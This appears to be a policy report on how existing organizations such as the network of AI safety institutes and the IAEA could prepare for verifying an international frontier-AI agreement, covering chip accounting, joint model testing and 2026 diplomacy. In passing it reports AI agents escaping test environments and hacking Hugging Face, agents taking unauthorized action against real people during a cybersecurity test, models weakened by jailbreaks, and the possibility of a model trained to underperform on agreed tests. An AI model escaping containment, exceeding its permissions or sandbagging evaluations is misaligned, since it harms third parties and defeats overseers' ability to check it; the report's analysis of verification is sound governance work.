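# Which existing organizations could prepare the way for an international AI verification body

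## What an AI verification body would do, and what can be prepared in advance

An AI verification body would check whether states are keeping an international agreement to limit advanced artificial intelligence. As of December 2026, neither such a body nor such an agreement exists. Verification here means checking in a way that produces evidence a rival would accept. This is demanding because the United States and China would each have to confirm the other's compliance without relying on its word, and without either country revealing its military and commercial secrets. The agreement would cover frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and probably compute, meaning the specialized chips that train and run those models and the processing those chips do.

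*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that whether states sign an AI treaty at all may depend on how well they can check each other. This is the main reason some people want to start work on verification before there is a treaty to verify.

### What a verifier would check

The most concrete task is counting chips. Training a frontier model takes a great many advanced chips working together for weeks or months, and only a few companies can make these chips. A state would declare how many it has and where they are. The verifier would compare the declaration with manufacturers' production and sales records, then visit sites to check serial numbers against the declared list.

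The number of hidden chips that would matter depends on what the agreement limits. Suppose it caps any single training run at 10^26 arithmetic operations, and suppose that a chip can perform 10^15 operations per second and achieves 40% of that in practice. Then N chips running for T seconds perform N × 0.4 × 10^15 × T operations. A hidden cluster of 100,000 chips would reach the cap in about 29 days and one of 10,000 chips in about 290 days, while 1,000 chips would need almost eight years. These are round numbers for illustration, but they show that a verifier could tolerate some errors in chip records and still detect the hidden clusters large enough to matter. The times will get shorter as chips get faster. Better training methods will also achieve the same capability with fewer operations, so the cap itself would need regular revision.

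Counting the chips in a data center reveals little about how they are used. A data center with 100,000 declared chips might be answering customers' questions, simulating the weather or training a forbidden model. The verifier has to tell these apart without reading the code or copying the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, which companies guard closely. Harack and colleagues describe a scheme in which states install narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centers and use a separate data center that both sides have inspected and trust. This second data center can run privacy-preserving computations, which give the inspecting side an answer without showing it the underlying data. One could imagine the hardware recording evidence of what the chips did, and the trusted data center re-running a sample of that work to check it against the declaration.

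Harack and colleagues conclude that none of this needs a scientific breakthrough, even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. Existing hardware would be enough for some agreements, while others would need major investment. Checking AI work in data centers looks feasible to them within a few years if states make a serious effort. They are much less hopeful about detailed rules for AI on mobile devices in sensitive areas such as weapons, where the political obstacles are severe. An early verification body would therefore probably cover only data centers.

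A third task is to check that declared models and research stay within the agreed limits. For models, the verifier could compare a developer's account of a training run with the data center's records. Research is harder to check. If an agreement restricted the use of AI to automate AI research, a promising experiment might need few chips and leave little physical trace, so inspectors would have to rely on company records, interviews and whistleblowers. Inspection without new technology is possible for some purposes, but it is more demanding for inspectors.

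Finally, someone has to decide what a discrepancy means. Five thousand missing chips could be a theft, a clerical error or part of a secret cluster. A workable procedure would let the verifier demand an explanation, visit the site if the explanation fell short, and report a technical finding to the member states, who would decide on a response. Separating the finding from the response makes it harder for the accused state to dismiss the finding as political. The agreement would also have to set the standard of proof and the time allowed for a reply. An illegal training run would take about 19 months on 5,000 chips of the kind described above, which leaves time for a careful inquiry, but only about 29 days on 100,000. A two-month procedure that began on the same day as the faster run would end about a month after the run finished.

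This work differs from evaluation, which means testing what an AI model can do and how it behaves. Suppose a company hands over a model and the testers find that it gives no useful help with biological weapons. They still don't know whether the company trained a second model somewhere else, or whether the model it later released was the one they tested. Verification would include evaluation if states set limits on capabilities, because somebody would have to measure them. But several of the organizations that people propose as a starting point for a verification body only evaluate models, or only assess published evidence about them, and that experience covers a fairly small part of the job.

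### Five kinds of preparation

Lead time is the time from a political decision to verify until the first credible inspections or measurements. A standing predecessor is an organization that exists before a treaty and builds expertise that a later verification body can take over. Incubation is its work of developing methods, staff, procedures and relationships. A preparatory commission also gets a permanent organization ready, but states set it up only after they have signed a treaty, and it dissolves when the permanent body takes over.

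Preparation has five parts, and they differ a good deal in how much anyone can do early.

**Technical methods** are the easiest to start on because engineers can design verification hardware, try to defeat it and build a pilot data center without a treaty. Harack and colleagues expect research now to lower both the cost of later verification and the security concerns it raises. Engineers might build for the wrong agreement, though, since a device that measures training runs is of limited use if states restrict something else.

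**Staff** can also be recruited and trained in advance. A verifier needs chip engineers, machine-learning researchers, accountants, and inspectors who know how to work at sites where the owner doesn't want them. It would compete for many of them with companies that pay far more. Their knowledge would also become outdated quickly, so staff hired five years before a treaty would need real work to keep it current.

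**Legal authority** mostly cannot be set up in advance. Inspectors need a right of entry, protection from prosecution and rules about what they may take off site, and only states can provide these. Lawyers can draft model inspection agreements now, and a government can require its own data centers to keep the records inspectors would want, but neither step gives foreign inspectors a right of entry.

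**Access to sites and companies** can be partly prepared in advance. Companies own most of the relevant data centers and nearly all of the relevant models, and some already let outside testers in on terms the companies choose. But an inspector investigating a suspected breach wants to see what the host would rather not show, and years of friendly visits may be poor practice for that.

The last thing to prepare is **trust between rivals**, which probably takes longest and depends most on who takes part. If American and Chinese engineers spent three years trying to break the same device, each government would have better grounds for believing the device's readings. An organization missing either country can build trust among its members, but not between the United States and China, which need it most.

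Work on some of these parts can proceed at the same time, so the lead time depends on the slowest sequence of steps rather than the total. Hiring inspectors two years early saves no time if they wait two years for hardware. Anyone who claims that an existing body would save time therefore needs to specify which part it would speed up and whether that part was holding up the rest.

### The political position in late 2026

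Interest in the subject rose sharply in the second half of 2026. In July, autonomous AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Stan, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who publishes as thezvi, reprinted it in full a day later in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, when it had 1,224 signers. He quotes an early count that put the signers at about 4% of staff across Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and close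 to 10% at Anthropic.

The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" that would make it possible to pace AI development later. They did not ask for a slowdown. Fortune (2026) connected the letter with verifying a slowdown and with nuclear arms control, but the word "verification" does not appear in the letter. In a personal statement, one signer, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, was more explicit and called for building the capacity for verifiable international coordination. The letter as a whole can naturally be read the same way, because the signers complain that no company or country dares to slow down alone, and a promise to slow down together is worth little if nobody can check it. However, they are particularly concerned about automated AI research, which is among the harder things to verify.

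On 21 September Finland's president published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Finland and Norway initiated the call, and leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed it. The Dutch government released it the next day, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission. The signatories include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa, the United Arab Emirates and the Netherlands, home of ASML, whose machines print the most advanced chips.

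The leaders want companies to accept mandatory testing before release, and governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN member states to "build on existing international mechanisms" and to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds. Stanciuc described the second of these functions as verifying compliance, which is a stronger commitment. An institution that enables verification might supply methods and equipment and leave states to judge compliance, whereas one that verifies compliance would have to reach its own findings. The leaders mention both existing mechanisms and a new institution without choosing between them.

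The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed as of 22 September, although Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency. The list stayed open, and by early October *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported 20 signatories besides Finland and Norway. The absence of the United States and China matters most for verification, because together they have most of the companies and data centers that a verifier would need to inspect.

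Both countries spoke on 23 September, when France convened the Security Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Amodei told the Council that states need evaluation and verification systems to assess frontier AI and check commitments, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). But Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted by the Center on International Cooperation. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* reported that the United States opposed a global regulatory body and wanted governments to build their own expertise and institutions while cooperating on best practices.

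China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulatory frameworks, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reported a few days later that China does not oppose international oversight as long as it is within a UN framework. That position does not commit China to accepting inspections. Russia's representative said that states should decide on controls nationally and that any dialogue should be intergovernmental and based on consensus, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the meeting, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026). The United States, China and Russia can each veto a Council resolution, so the Council is unlikely to create a verification body soon.

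The two main powers made more progress with each other. Donald Trump hosted Xi Jinping at the White House the day after the Council met, with AI on the agenda, and the Center on International Cooperation mentions a narrow US–China deal on AI incidents in those weeks. Incident reporting involves much less than inspection, but such arrangements help officials from the two sides get to know each other, and this one needed no new institution. Mowshowitz's collection of reactions to the July letter includes the view that a pacing mechanism could begin with the United States and China alone. If an agreement starts that way, a body with nearly 200 members may be an awkward place to have prepared for it.

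The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Government of the Netherlands published on 10 November, holds that no state, company or international organization can manage all the risks of frontier AI alone. The same day, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety and promised shutdown mechanisms, though the French group CeSIA complained that the text had no means of enforcement (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

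At the close of a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year and to put independent, credible oversight in place (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that states should agree on common methods to "evaluate and verify risks" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Verifying a risk is closer to evaluation than to checking whether a state has kept its commitments, so even this call leaves open whether the UN would inspect anyone. Guterres is stepping down after a decade in office (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, 2026), so a successor will inherit the deadline.

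### Prepare now, or build later

The literature review *International AI Institutions* separates proposals to adapt existing organizations from proposals to create new ones. It focuses on new institutions because they may be better suited to such a novel technology and such high stakes, but acknowledges that states have recently preferred to extend existing norms and bodies. For verification, the disagreement is as much about when each kind of organization would do the work as about which should own it, since an existing organization could do the early work and then hand everything to a new one.

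People who want to begin now within an existing organization point out that verification hardware may take years to develop, and that the political opportunity may come suddenly, perhaps after a disaster, and soon pass. An existing organization already has a budget, a legal personality and member states that talk to each other. The usual candidates are the network of AI safety institutes, the International Atomic Energy Agency, the OECD and the UN's scientific panel on AI.

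Those who would wait prefer a purpose-built inspectorate created by the agreement itself. They can fairly say that nobody yet knows what the agreement will limit or who will join it, and that states designed every candidate's membership and mandate for some other purpose. Preparation could even do harm. If a scientific panel or a testing network started to look like an early version of an inspectorate, the US objection to global governance would apply to it too, and it might lose cooperation it now has. And governments that truly want a verifier can quickly provide it with money and experts.

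Both camps can accept research on verification methods in universities and national laboratories. They disagree about whether an international organization has to host the work before states agree. The case for hosting it early is good if developing methods and building trust between rivals would delay the first inspections. It is much weaker if the delay would come from obtaining legal authority, because no existing body can grant itself the right to enter a data center.

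## The network of AI safety institutes

The network of AI safety institutes has the most direct experience of frontier models among the existing organizations that might prepare for verification. AI safety institutes are government offices that test advanced AI models and study their risks. Ten of them launched the network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, six months after a summit in Seoul produced the plan. The ten are from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The membership was the same in July 2026, and China is not a member.

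In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) set out to research the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, develop common testing practices, find shared ways to interpret the results, and involve countries at all levels of development. Its stated aims did not include checking whether states keep an agreement.

The network has very little organization behind it. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) described it as more a gathering of separate entities than an entity in itself. Just before its launch, it had no secretariat, no dedicated funding and no formal procedure for admitting members or making decisions. The British and American institutes did most of the organizing. Britain is the coordinator for 2026, according to *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published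 by the British institute (UK AISI, now officially the AI Security Institute). The network started out without the budget and legal personality that people cite as reasons to favor existing organizations.

The members met in Vancouver in July 2025 and in San Diego that December. Around the time of the San Diego meeting, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) used the old name in July, and the British and American institutes were both using the new one by February 2026. UK AISI explained the change by saying that the network had "re-focused" on the science of evaluation.

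The US institute has had three names in two years. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation by June 2025. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November 2026 that it is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

### The joint tests

The network's main product so far is three joint testing exercises. The first took place in October and November 2024, and Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes it in detail. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an openly available model from Meta, on public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. They wanted to learn whether three governments could run the same test and get the same score, so it didn't matter that one benchmark,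 a set of grade-school math problems called GSM8K, was already so easy that it no longer distinguished strong models.

The institutes' scores for the same model differed at first. Singapore scored it at 89.9%, Britain at 94.8% and the United States at 96.4%. All three had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams had used the same examples. The institutes then exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced Singapore's lower score to how the software picked the final answer out of the model's text and how long it let the model reason. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. The British and American scores still differed by 1.6 points.

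On a second benchmark, which tested reading comprehension, the institutes got different results that debugging could not reconcile. On a scale of 0 to 100, the model scored 82.7 in the American test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in Britain's. The model scored higher in the American test because the US institute had asked it to reason before answering and had spent longer refining the instructions. If a treaty had banned models that score above 80, only the US institute would have found a violation.

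For the second exercise, in February 2025, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore led the exercise, while *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) also names Japan and the United Kingdom as leaders. The models' safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English. They were weakest against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules. Human reviewers sometimes changed their verdict when they saw the same case a second time.

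In July 2025 the network published a third exercise, on AI agents, which plan, use software tools and carry out tasks by themselves. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, again lists Japan as a joint leader. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led the work on cybersecurity.

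Singapore's part used about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. Even in its best language, one model passed only about 57% of the tasks and the other about 35%, though refusing a harmless request also counted as a failure. Two other AI models graded the results and disagreed with human graders 23% and 28% of the time, usually by being too lenient. Canada's team noticed that some attempts at harmful tasks in Farsi stopped halfway because the models could not use the tools in that language. The team expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improved.

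The cybersecurity tests had problems that matter more for a verifier. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the British, EU and Australian offices ran two models through 40 professional-level hacking challenges and a second set of 79 tasks, ten times each. Faults in the test environment affected 13% to 40% of the tasks the models failed, depending on the model and the benchmark, so the scores may understate what the models could do. On roughly half of the 79 tasks, a model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others, so whether it counts as able to do the task depends on how many attempts the tester allows.

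The report's summary of findings also mistakenly swaps the results for two models. According to the detailed analysis, higher temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, hurt Model E and left Model F almost unaffected. This is a small error in a cooperative research exercise, but if the report accused a state of breaking a treaty, that state's lawyers would raise it first.

The United States is not listed as a participant in the second or third exercise, although the cybersecurity teams used test code that the US institute had written.

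### The best-practice document

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished its first guidance document in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The document, a *Best Practice* on automated evaluation of language models, describes the steps of a test in order: deciding why the test is necessary, defining exactly what it should measure, choosing a benchmark, fixing the procedure, running it and looking for bugs.

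Some of the advice addresses the trouble the institutes had in 2024. Testers should score all models' answers the same way. They may vary the prompts to find the most a model can do, since a prompt that suits one model may hide another's ability. If they do, they should record each change and its effect. They should also check automated grading against human judgment on a sample of answers.

However, the document covers only tests that others have already built and that software can grade. It leaves out AI agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, studies of whether a model helps people do harm, and tests of how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do. It also leaves out the interpretation of results, which was one of the network's founding priorities. It is intended for private testers whose customers are deciding whether to adopt an AI product. Agents are next on the network's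 agenda.

### What a treaty verifier could use

If an agreement limited models' capabilities, a verifier would need tests that produce the same results in Washington and Beijing. The joint exercises are good evidence of what negotiators would have to settle beforehand, including the prompts, the number of attempts, the answer length and the software that reads the answers. The institutes also have practice in finding out why two results differ, which is probably their most transferable skill and one that few other groups of governments have tried to develop.

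But everyone in these exercises wanted to agree. Singapore corrected its score because three friendly teams opened their code to each other. A state with something to hide could withhold its logs, train a model to do badly on the agreed test, or hand over a different model from the one it uses. The institutes have not faced this problem in their joint work because they chose the models themselves.

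The institutes can test foreign models without anyone's permission if the developer has released them. In April 2026, the US institute evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with openly available weights, according to NIST (the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal laboratory that houses the institute). UK AISI lists a joint British and American assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, another Chinese model. The institutes cannot test secret models this way, and those are the ones a treaty partner would worry about.

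A verifier would also have to keep the models it tests under control. UK AISI has disclosed that AI agents took sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations during one of its routine cybersecurity tests. The institute deserves credit for reporting this, but a government deciding whether to let foreign testers handle its most capable model would ask about it.

The bigger gap is hardware. Neither the three exercises nor the guidance document covers counting chips or working out what a data center has used them for. None of the exercises involved inspecting a site, let alone one whose owner was trying to mislead the inspectors. The nearest thing is a research agreement between the US institute and OpenMined, a nonprofit that works on privacy-preserving computation.

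All this limits how much lead time the network could save. It has started work on an agreed way to measure a model's capabilities, which could bring the first inspections forward if the lack of one is what delays them. Better benchmarks will not help if the inspections have to wait for verification hardware.

### The case for the network

Supporters of the network can argue that adding chip specialists to an office that understands AI would be easier than teaching AI to an organization that has never tested a model. The British and American institutes have tested models before release, including OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The institutes are inside governments, so their staff can get security clearances and work on classified questions about weapons. Engineers and scientists do the work, and the three institutes in the pilot produced joint results within about two months.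 The network includes the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, and, through the EU, the Netherlands, home of ASML.

In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a treaty centered on the institutes. They call it a conditional treaty because developers could continue their work as long as the institutes judged the risk acceptable. Two of the three work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit.

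The treaty would apply to any model whose training used more than a certain amount of compute. Scholefield and colleagues would let the institutes set the threshold, decide how to calculate it and revise it as training methods improve, perhaps adding other measures. The proposals the paper reviews set thresholds ranging from 10^21 operations, in a draft treaty by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, to 10^25, from the campaign group PauseAI.

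Where the threshold falls in that range greatly affects what a verifier has to monitor. One chip of the kind used in the earlier example would reach a threshold of 10^21 in about 29 days. Reaching 10^25 in the same time would take 10,000 chips, and reaching 10^26, the level at which the Biden administration required companies to report, would take 100,000. A verifier enforcing the lowest threshold would have to track individual chips all over the world, while one enforcing the highest could concentrate on a small number of very large sites. Delegating the choice of threshold to the institutes therefore also lets them decide how intrusive the inspections have to be.

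Suppose a company plans a training run above the threshold. Its cloud provider has to verify the company's identity and report how much compute it uses. The institutes approve a schedule of tests during training, and they or another public body can examine at least some of the model's inner workings. They may also ask for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk stays below a set limit. Accredited private auditors check the company's security, its risk management and whether its staff take safety seriously. If the institutes decide that the risk is unacceptable, the government responsible has to make the company pause. The same rules would ideally cover military models.

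The weak point is the standard of proof, since under the treaty the institutes should be convinced that a model does *not* pose an unacceptable risk. Yet Scholefield and colleagues also quote the British institute's view that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. They cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who points out that a model that fails a test of some dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. Testing is therefore best at clearing weak models, but the treaty is about strong ones. The institutes would have to stop a lot of development on thin evidence or accept a lower standard of proof. Safety cases might help, since they can draw on other kinds of evidence, but somebody would still have to judge them.

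It is also unclear which institute would test which models. Scholefield and colleagues expect that each institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own jurisdiction, so the institutes would have to recognize one another's results. This division of labor is sensible among allies, but between the United States and China it would mean that each country tests its own companies and the other accepts the results on trust, which verification is supposed to make unnecessary.

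To check compliance, the proposal relies on customs and financial records, reports of chip sales, remote monitoring of data centers, inspections and, after more research, devices built into the chips. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international institution might carry out the inspections to reduce suspicion between states, but they do not say that the network should be that institution. So even in the proposal that gives the institutes the most authority, their main job is to judge models, and a separate inspectorate may have to inspect the data centers. The institutes would still help prepare for verification by doing part of the research on it and reporting every year on technical questions that affect an agreement.

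### Access by permission

Critics can object that most institutes have access to frontier models only because companies allow it. Adan and colleagues noted in 2024 that the EU's AI Office was the only member of the network with significant regulatory authority. The British institute, the best-resourced in the network, had no legal power to make a developer hand over a model or delay a release.

The American arrangements are also voluntary. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reported new agreements with those three companies in May 2026, and said the institute had renegotiated its older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. In August the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September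 that the framework was still unpublished.

Working through the network could even reduce the institutes' access. Adan and colleagues warned that companies might share less with one institute if they expected the results to reach nine others, and advised against giving the whole network access to unreleased models.

A treaty could make testing a legal requirement instead of leaving it to companies' permission. Governments that sign it can pass legislation, as the EU has done, and the leaders who issued September's call for control of frontier AI already want mandatory testing before release. Companies have also become more willing. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signers, welcomed calls from frontier companies to place outside evaluators inside their operations. The signers want those evaluators to keep full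 editorial control and take no payment that depends on their findings.

This reply mostly works for the period after a treaty. It is weaker for the years of incubation, when an institute that offends a company risks losing the access its staff learn from. It also does not address secret models, because a company cannot permit tests of a model it denies having.

### Whose interests the institutes serve

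Each institute works for its own government, and the American one says so openly. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (February 2026) states that the US participates to advance technical practices that promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The American institute also promised to keep advocating for US interests in the network's discussions. The Commerce Secretary has instructed it to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to help industry write voluntary standards. It supports common measurement, but nothing in the statement suggests an interest in checking compliance with a treaty, and a Chinese official could reasonably take "authoritarian influence" to mean China.

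The institute has since lost some of its independence. PBS News reported that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. According to the same Associated Press story, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), the institute is tiny, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Nine months earlier, the network had agreed that evaluations should be transparent and repeatable.

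Verification between rivals does not seem to need neutral experts. If an American and a Chinese laboratory test the same model and get the same result, each government has better evidence than a neutral laboratory could give it, because each trusts its own people. The 2024 pilot shows on a small scale how this would work, since comparing three national results exposed the error in one of them. National loyalty therefore seems a much smaller problem than it did at first. But this approach depends on laboratories showing each other their code and logs. An institute that no longer publishes could still do that in private, although outsiders could not tell whether it did.

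### A narrower network

Dropping the word "safety" looks like a retreat, and the guidance document supports that reading. In 2024 the members talked about minimizing harm from advanced AI, but by 2026 they were writing advice on automated benchmarks to encourage "trusted adoption".

The change can be defended, because a verifier's job is to measure, and "measurement" describes that work better than "safety" does. The new name's dullness may also be useful. The United States opposes anything that resembles global governance of AI but is still a member, and it might not have stayed in a network whose mission sounded more ambitious. The institutes were also already concentrating on methods in the 2024 pilot, before the name changed.

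The network's narrower scope probably matters more than its name. Verifiers have to interpret results, deal with agents and allow for people who want to cheat, and the network has put off all of this work or left it to others. It could still take up these subjects, and its plans for agents are a start. Counting chips would be a much larger step, because members would have to agree that preparing for an arms-control agreement is part of their job.

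### The question of China

China's absence is the most serious objection, because an AI treaty would be of little use without China. Scholefield and colleagues say that their treaty would need to include both the United States and China. In March 2025 they wrote that China had no official national institute, although five Chinese organizations together did similar work. If that is still true, it is unclear which organization the network would invite.

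Adan and colleagues suggest admitting China as an associate member. It could then join working groups and use some shared resources, but not vote. Britain did something similar at its 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, where Chinese officials attended only some of the meetings. Alternatively, the network could admit individual Chinese institutions as observers. Candidates include the Shanghai AI Lab, which built a widely used platform for evaluating models, and the China Academy for Information and Communications Technology, which runs its own evaluations and belongs to a government ministry.

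Both the network's members and China have reasons to refuse Chinese membership. American officials worry that China would misuse what it learned, and members that handle sensitive results would probably share less if a rival took part. The US institute seems unlikely to welcome China into a group that it joined partly to counter authoritarian influence. China prefers a UN framework and may not want second-class membership in a group that its rivals founded.

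The network could plausibly develop benchmarks now and offer them to China later, since the guidance is public and anyone can repeat a test on an open model. This is less plausible for verification hardware, because Chinese engineers would want to try to break it before accepting it.

A short project of the kind Adan and colleagues recommend for outside participants is more promising, because a failed collaboration would end with the project. The 2024 pilot would be easy to repeat with a Chinese laboratory as the fourth participant. It used an open model and public questions, so nobody would have to reveal secrets, and the teams would learn whether American and Chinese engineers can settle a disagreement over a test score.

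## The International Atomic Energy Agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has decades of experience inspecting governments that may be lying to it. The safety institutes know more about AI models but have never inspected an unwilling host. States founded the IAEA in 1957, with headquarters in Vienna, to spread the peaceful uses of nuclear technology and to check that countries do not divert it to weapons. The agency checks this through safeguards, a system of accounting, monitoring and inspection for nuclear material that most countries must accept under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT).

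### What people mean by an "IAEA for AI"

Most people who use the phrase "IAEA for AI" want to copy the agency's design. They imagine a new organization that would set safety standards for AI, inspect data centers and perhaps run an emergency center like the one the agency keeps for nuclear accidents. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) lists OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and some scholars among those who have looked to the agency as a model. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, also favors this model. He writes in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* that the new body would need access to chip supply chains and the largest data centers, and enough credibility that nearly every government accepts its facts. Ivonne A-Baki, a candidate for UN secretary-general, made a looser comparison in September when she called for regulating AI like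 nuclear weapons (Lrytas, *Kandidatė į JT vadoves*, 2026).

Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy thinks an AI counterpart to the IAEA is unlikely and verification "technically practically impossible", according to Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026). He points to the secrecy of advanced work, the huge number of users and the speed at which the technology spreads. These are good reasons to doubt that anyone could verify a comprehensive ban on AI, the case he raises, but they are much weaker objections to an agreement that covers only very large data centers.

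A more modest idea is to borrow the agency's methods and leave open who would use them. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looks for an AI equivalent of each of 24 tools that the agency uses to evaluate states, without arguing for or against a new agency.

Hardly anyone proposes that the IAEA itself incubate AI verification, with its own staff and under its own Board of Governors. Brundage envisions a new institution. Krawec suggests the OECD's Global Partnership on AI as a possible home for research on AI verification. According to Xinhua, when Guterres called in November for common ways to verify AI risks, he singled out the UN's scientific panel and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Enthusiasm for an "IAEA for AI" is therefore weak evidence that anyone wants the IAEA to take on this work.

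### How safeguards work, and what would carry over

Safeguards start with a declaration. The operator of a nuclear facility measures all the material there and lists its type, quantity, location and form, such as pellets, powder or gas. The state passes the list to the agency, which keeps it confidential. Krawec's equivalent for data centers is a hardware inventory report, in which the operator would privately list its chips, processors, memory, storage, networking equipment and cooling systems. Such reports are not technically hard to produce, but Krawec rates their feasibility as low because no central body has the power to demand them, an obstacle that a treaty would remove.

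States can also voluntarily report more to the agency than it requires. Some report exports of uranium ore concentrate, shipping routes or transactions too small to require a declaration, and they may report monthly or quarterly even though the formal report is due once a year. AI companies already do something similar when they publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. Krawec proposes that they add summaries of the compute they used, known cases of misuse and the outside audits they took part in, and rates this as moderately feasible. Because these disclosures would be voluntary, a verifier would learn the least about the companies that concerned it most.

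The next step is material accounting, which works like a bank reconciliation. The agency calculates:

material unaccounted for = (opening inventory + additions − removals) − closing inventory

The gap between recorded and measured nuclear material is rarely zero, because nobody can measure powders and liquids perfectly. The agency compares this gap with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. A plant that handled 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1% could be wrong by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, even if nobody had stolen any.

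Chips are easier to account for because they come in whole numbers and have serial numbers. Suppose a data center starts the year with 100,000 chips, receives 20,000, ships out 5,000 and scraps 3,000. It should have 112,000. If inspectors find 110,500, then 1,500 are missing, and measurement error cannot explain the difference. A cluster of 1,500 chips of the kind in the earlier example would need more than five years to perform 10^26 operations. But if twenty data centers each lost 1,500 chips, the combined 30,000 could perform that many in about 96 days. A "significant quantity" of chips would therefore have to apply to the whole country, since each site's loss could look harmless.

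Accounting can reveal that uranium is missing, but not that a model has been copied, because copying the weights leaves the original in place. Brundage wants inspectors to watch for both missing chips and weights leaving on thumb drives, but only the missing chips would show up in the accounts.

Between visits, the agency relies on seals and cameras. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container, and a camera records what moves through a room. If both are undisturbed, inspectors can trust their last measurement and don't have to repeat it. The agency calls this continuity of knowledge. This would work well for chips in storage or for a data center that a state had agreed to shut down, but badly for a busy data center, where technicians replacing failed parts would keep breaking the seals. A camera at the loading dock would catch chips leaving, but one in the hall could not show what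 the chips were doing. That would require verification hardware, which the agency doesn't have.

Inspectors then visit to compare the operator's records with the declaration, count items, take measurements and check the seals. Many states have also accepted an Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit places other than those where the state has declared material, usually with a day's notice. Much of this expertise carries over to AI verification, including how to pick a random sample of serial numbers, work under escort and keep the host's secrets.

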